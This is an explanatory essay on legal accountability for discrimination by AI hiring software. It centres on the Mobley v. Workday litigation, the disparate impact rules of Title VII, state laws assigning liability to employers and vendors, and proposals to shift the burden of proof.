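Recruiters discriminated long before they had software, so a human decision may be worse than the automated one it replaces. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed little racial preference without AI, but people choosing between invented candidates in a study may behave better than recruiters filling real jobs. The same experiment shows that deferring to software can work in an applicant's favour. If the software is fairer than the reviewer, following it will reduce discrimination.

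One executive in the study by Surati and colleagues had not wanted to hire a candidate because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT put her on a shortlist, she did well on an assessment, and the executive hired her. The shortlist led the executive to reconsider a weak reason for rejecting her, though this case does not show that ChatGPT chose well in general.

AI can also push recruiters towards less reliable methods. Several of those interviewed distrusted polished applications, suspecting that AI had written them, and treated a résumé that matched the advert too well as a warning sign. They relied instead on "gut instinct" and whether someone would fit the company's culture. Such judgements can easily be biased, as one recruiter acknowledged. A rule that only adds a person to the process could give these instincts more influence.

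In the experiments with AI interviews, the software gave the people making hiring decisions more to consider, but a score or ranking often gives them a reason to examine applications less closely. A rule requiring a human decision is therefore most promising when it also requires reviewers to examine the application itself and give job-related reasons for their choice.

Employers would also need to check the reviewers' decisions for bias. Suppose the software passes 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and recruiters then interview 40 from the first group and 30 from the second. The impact ratio for the whole process is 0.75, but an audit of the software alone would report a ratio of 1, meaning no disparity.

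## Making employers and vendors liable for discrimination

Rejected applicants can sue over discrimination even where no law mentions hiring software, because American discrimination law covers selection tests and scores of every kind. But they have to prove their case, and the employer or vendor usually holds the evidence. The best-known lawsuit of this kind, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

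### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about a power company that demanded diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. In 1991, Congress wrote the rules for these claims into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The rules divide a claim into three steps, and the burden of proof moves from one side to the other.

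Suppose 600 White and 200 Black people apply to a company whose résumé ranker deducts points for gaps in employment. The ranker passes 240 of the White applicants (40%) and 56 of the Black applicants (28%).

First, the applicants must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The impact ratio here is 0.70, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.2% of the time. If nobody can separate the parts of the employer's process, Title VII lets applicants challenge the whole process as one practice.

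The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It would need evidence of validity, so an employer that bought the ranker based on a sales presentation should lose at this point.

If the employer does have the evidence, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to use another method that would work as well with less disparity. Suppose the same ranker without the deduction for gaps predicts performance equally well and passes 240 White and 72 Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.90. But applicants can't find this out themselves, because they don't have the software to run that version.

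An employer cannot defend a discriminatory ranker by pointing to a balanced final result. The Supreme Court decided in 1982 that people whom a test unfairly eliminates have a claim even if the employer later promotes enough members of their group to balance the totals.

The rules for age and disability are different. In an age case, the employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, and applicants cannot then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Disability law forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related.

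These claims would not necessarily help the payroll applicant whose record shows a false two-year gap. An employer may lawfully reject people for a foolish reason, as long as it does not disadvantage a protected group more than others. She would need to show that the parser's mistakes, or the penalty for gaps, disproportionately harmed women or another protected group she belongs to.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

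Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He says that one application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected at 1:50 a.m., and that another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, so software could infer his race and approximate age.

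Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. This avoids a hundred separate lawsuits, but federal law covers only employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and Workday says it is just a software vendor. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday fell into any of these categories. Mobley amended it, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then filed a brief supporting him, as the law firm Seyfarth describes. In July, Lin let the case continue.

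She rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because an agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the adverts himself. But she accepted that Workday could be an agent. On this theory, a company becomes liable when an employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does the task with people or with software.

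Lin reasoned that if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable as the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The employer alone would therefore be responsible for a yes-or-no screening question it wrote, but the vendor could share responsibility if its model gave an applicant a score of 71, even if the employer chose the cut-off of 75.

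At the hearing, Lin also asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. This is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

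Lin dismissed the claims that Workday itself discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. That limits what the applicants can win. Under Title VII, someone who proves disparate impact can get lost pay and a court order to stop the practice, but not damages for distress or punitive damages.

The 100 rejections did much to make the allegations plausible, which is all a judge requires at this stage, but they are weaker evidence of discrimination than they appear. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that average chance on each application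 would be rejected 100 times in a row about once in 2,700 attempts, but someone with a 3% chance would be about once in 20. Among so many applicants, some long runs of rejections must happen even without discrimination. The speed and hour of the rejections suggest automation, which is lawful in itself.

### The nationwide age collective

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. In an age case, such a group is called a collective, and people have to opt in to it. The decision was preliminary, and its only direct effect was that the court would approve a notice inviting people to join.

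The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition of this phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. The software must also have either passed this result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" could belong to the collective, but Lin left open whether someone rated "good" could.

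Workday objected that its customers use different features, that some members of the group were unqualified, and that others had received interviews. Lin replied that the central question, whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage, was common to all members of the group. People can ask a court to stop a discriminatory practice without proving that they would have got the job, because the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, but to collect money each person may have to show what they lost.

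Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept that the number of people allegedly wronged was a reason not to notify them. In July 2025, she expanded the group to include people screened with tools from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

The age claim could still fail on a question of law. Two federal appeals courts, which cover states including Illinois, Florida and Georgia, have ruled that the age discrimination act does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin ruled in March 2026 that it does, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360. Workday can raise the issue again after a final judgment, so the applicants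 could spend years proving that the tools discriminate by age and still lose because they were not yet employees.

### Who holds the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need to know whom the software scored, what scores those people received and which groups they belong to. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on a dispute over this evidence on 29 May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

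Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and under the contract quoted in CDF Labor Law (2026), each customer owns its content. The contract lets Workday disclose the data under a court order, but Beeler decided that this did not give Workday a right to obtain it on demand. The applicants had also subpoenaed employers, some of which told them to ask Workday.

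Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday possesses the data, since the data is on Workday's servers. In July the answer was again no. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the data is in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday may not freely open.

Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but she held that saying they exist did not give up the privilege. The company can therefore tell reporters, as it did in June, that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, while the applicants cannot see the tests to check that claim.

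| Evidence | Who has it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' records and scores | Employers, in accounts on Workday's servers | Workday does not have to produce them |
| Workday's bias tests | Workday | Privileged |
| Names of customers that used HiredScore's AI | Workday | Workday must identify them |
| Reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce | Workday | Workday must produce them |

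The last item is relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. It may show what the company knew about possible disparities, but data on one employer's workforce is a poor substitute for the records of thousands of employers.

Each ruling has a sensible reason. A cloud company should not be free to search its customers' files, and clients need to speak frankly with lawyers. But together the rulings leave the applicants without access to the vendor's model or the employer's data. The applicants can keep pursuing employers one at a time, but this will be slow, since Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

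### California law and signs of illness

Three more applicants have joined Mobley as named plaintiffs, and in June 2026 Lin ruled on their additions to the case. The first question was whether people outside California could sue under that state's discrimination law. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at the hearing Lin called Workday's objection "odd", because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries instead.

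In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain why the judge allowed the claims. Workday allegedly designs, maintains and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the alleged misconduct happened in the state even if the applicant lives elsewhere. She also relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so applicants do not first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law. If her decision survives an appeal, California's rules will have a much wider reach, because many technology companies have their headquarters there.

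The second question was whether software can discriminate against applicants because of illnesses they never mention. Jill Hughes has asthma and has survived cancer. In March, Lin had dismissed her disability claim because the complaint did not explain how the tools could detect either condition. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that they could. Hughes then argued more specifically that the software picks up medical leave, interruptions in work and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and Lin let that claim proceed.

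The theory is believable, because a program can penalise a gap without identifying cancer as its cause. To prove it, Hughes needs evidence that the tools used such gaps, that this lowered the scores of people with health conditions, and that it affected her own applications.

Lin threw out two other additions for procedural reasons: a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday is liable because it screens its own applicants with the same tools. Neither decision addressed whether the software is fair.

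### The hearing in March 2027

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday objected and separately asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members will have to sue individually, and few rejected applicants could pay for experts to analyse a vendor's software.

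Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It adds that the disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and had different settings for each customer.

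The missing analysis is a serious weakness at this point in a case, because without it the plaintiffs have not completed even the first step of a disparate impact claim. But the argument is also partly circular, since Workday has successfully resisted producing the records that would show whom its AI scored. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used to estimate ages. This would give the wrong age for people who studied late, but it should be accurate enough for a comparison across thousands of applicants.

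Workday also argues that the applicants' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at any employer, so this reveals little about bias. A better test is whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the feature was on. Suppose that 30% of older and 33% of younger applicants reach an interview without the feature, a ratio of 0.91, and that 24% and 33% do with it, a ratio of 0.73. If the employers were otherwise similar, this would be good evidence that the feature caused the drop. The employers have the data for such a comparison, which might well clear Workday.

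### Several vendors and one rejection

Workday supplies most of the tools in dispute, but many employers build their hiring systems from several vendors' parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that discrimination law assumes one employer controls hiring from start to finish, and that this assumption is wrong for such systems.

The payroll applicant's case shows why blame is hard to assign. The parser lost a date, the ranker deducted seven points for the resulting gap, and the employer rejected everyone below 75. She would have passed if the parser had kept the date, if the ranker had ignored gaps, or if the employer had set its cut-off at 70. Each company can truthfully say that its part alone would not have harmed her.

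Suppose the parser makes this mistake with 10% of résumés laid out in a foreign style and 2% of others. The parser's maker may consider this a minor formatting problem, because it does not know that another company's ranker gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their records. The ranker's maker may have tested its product only on perfectly parsed records and found no disparity. The employer sees only that fewer immigrants reach the shortlist.

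Finding the cause of discrimination does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. The employer has a legal duty to stop discriminating but cannot change the parser, and the company that can change it may have no duty to the employer's applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that specify who must fix which fault, how quickly and at whose expense. A large employer could insist on such a contract, but a small one will normally have to accept the vendor's standard terms, so the law needs a default rule for employers that cannot negotiate.

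Title VII lets applicants challenge an employer's hiring process as a whole when its parts cannot be separated, leaving the employer and its vendors to argue over who is to blame. This approach works less well against a vendor that controls only one part.

### State laws on employers' and vendors' liability

Illinois House Bill 3773, which took effect in January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Complainants do not have to show that the employer intended to discriminate. The bill does not specify a defence for job-related tools, so courts will have to decide whether the usual defence applies. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and later sue.

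The same bill forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. In a segregated city like Chicago, a person's zip code can reveal a lot about their race. But the rule is narrow, because an employer that scores commuting distance uses almost the same information, and the clause does not mention colleges, dialect or employment gaps. Applicants can still challenge those under the general ban on discriminatory effects, but they need statistics to do so, whereas a zip code is easy to find in a model's inputs.

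California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decisions that took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that a company that screens applicants with software on an employer's behalf can be the employer's agent, which supports the theory in Mobley's case. They also define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. Applicants generally have three years to complain to the state, so the records should still exist when an investigator requests them.

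Under the Californian rules, evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defence. A court can consider how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the company responded. This gives employers a reason to test and to act on the results. A company that relies on its tests as a defence will probably have to reveal them, which would limit the secrecy that Workday won.

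Colorado's new act, in force from January 2027, divides fault between the employer and the vendor when an applicant brings a discrimination claim under existing law. Suppose a court awards $50,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. In ordinary injury cases in Colorado, each defendant generally pays only its own share, which here would be $30,000 for the employer and $20,000 for the vendor. A vendor then has a reason to fix its product, and an employer does not have to pay for a fault it could not detect. But if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the vendor's share. The percentages can also be arbitrary when every part was necessary for the harm, as with the payroll applicant's three companies.

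Connecticut's 2026 act bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest employer liability rule in any state. That seems exaggerated, since blaming the software was never much of a defence to disparate impact, which does not depend on who or what made the choice.

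| State | What the law adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Ban on AI with discriminatory effects, and on zip codes as proxies | Other proxies need statistical proof |
| California | Vendors can be agents, tests count as evidence, four years of records | Applicants still have to obtain the records |
| Colorado | Fault divided between employer and vendor | No obvious way to calculate the shares |
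| Connecticut | No defence based on the use of AI | Changes little in existing law |

### The federal retreat

These state laws matter more because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rule. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order gave the Attorney General and the chair of the EEOC 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on disparate impact. It also directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws.

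According to the order, the rule pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, and so to treat people as members of groups. In September 2025, the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close complaints based only on disparate impact. A year earlier, the agency had supported Mobley's attempt to hold a vendor liable.

Neither decision repeals disparate impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII and only Congress can remove, and private lawsuits like Mobley's continue. But applicants have lost the EEOC as an investigator, and it can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. Those are the records that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to obtain. Few private cases exist to replace the EEOC's investigations. Experts cited in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal attribute the small number to the complexity of the technology and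 to applicants not knowing that employers use it.

The retreat may also weaken arguments in court. Lin gave weight to the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants can bring age claims, and a judge might give less weight to the view of an agency that had changed its position.

Some states have moved the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under its own discrimination law, and these rules cover automated hiring tools. New York amended its Human Rights Law that month to confirm that it allows disparate impact claims. An applicant's protection therefore depends increasingly on where she applies. California's law may help applicants elsewhere when the vendor is based in California, but only if higher courts agree with Lin.

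### Moving the burden of proof

Ajunwa, the legal scholar who argued for compulsory audits, has also proposed a new type of legal claim called "discrimination per se". It resembles the rule in accident law that a driver who breaks a safety law is presumed careless. An applicant would point to a practice so likely to discriminate that the law should presume it does, such as scoring people on a close proxy for race. The employer would then have to prove that the practice was not discriminatory. Applicants would not need to provide statistics, which they can rarely collect.

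Deciding which practices qualify is difficult. Zip codes are a reasonable candidate, and Illinois has in effect already chosen them. Employment gaps are harder to judge because they are sometimes relevant to current skills. If every feature that correlates with a protected trait counted, almost any résumé would contain one, and employers would have to defend every tool they use, including a simple keyword search.

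A narrower approach is to presume a disparity when a company withholds the evidence. American guidelines already let federal agencies infer an adverse impact if an employer has not kept the required records and employs unusually few people from a group. European law goes further by requiring the employer to prove that it did not discriminate once an applicant shows facts that suggest it did. In a 2012 case, a German company had twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin, Galina Meister, without interviewing her or giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to see the company's file on the person it hired, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as evidence against it.

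For a résumé ranker, such a rule might require the applicant to show that the software scored her and that she had asked for pass rates by group. If neither the employer nor the vendor supplied them, the court would presume a disparity and consider whether the score is job-related. A company that passed 40% of one group and 39% of another could end the case by submitting one page of figures. That seems fairer than the current position, in which the applicant loses because the employer and vendor hold the data.

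The presumption would still be hard on some employers. A firm with 30 applicants cannot produce meaningful pass rates, and many firms do not know their applicants' race or disabilities. It would make the most sense for large employers and for vendors, which could combine results from many customers. A credit-reporting claim like the one against Eightfold avoids the problem because it does not depend on unequal results, but it also does nothing to reduce them.

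### Quotas and the incentive not to test

The executive order's concern about quotas is a serious one. In the example of the 800 applicants, the company could equalise its pass rates by advancing 24 more Black applicants, whereas proving that its ranker is valid might take a study of 200 hires. A cautious employer may prefer to adjust the numbers, and would be more tempted to do so if lawsuits were easier to bring.

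The 1991 ban on separate cut-offs for each race already rules out the crudest way of doing so. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. An employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case before it takes such a step because of race. It can still choose a better model before it scores anyone and apply that model to everyone.

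Disparate impact law also never requires equal results from an employer whose score is valid and has no equally good alternative. The pressure towards quotas comes largely from the cost of proving validity. Employers could reduce that cost by sharing validation studies, or vendors could pay for testing and spread the cost over many customers, and applicants would keep their right to sue.

The worry about testing is better founded. Bussing advises employers to monitor their results but admits that the problem with looking is that they may find something. After the ruling on Workday's tests, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that the results stay privileged. This is sound advice for a client, but it may leave applicants with the least public evidence of bias at the companies most worried about it.

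Complete immunity for companies that test their software would be too generous, because a company could find a serious fault and keep selling the product. Legislators could require companies to disclose their test figures and let them keep only their lawyers' advice confidential. They could also reduce damages for a company that found a fault and fixed it promptly. A company that had run no tests would get no reduction, and if it also refused to release its data, the court could presume that its software discriminated.
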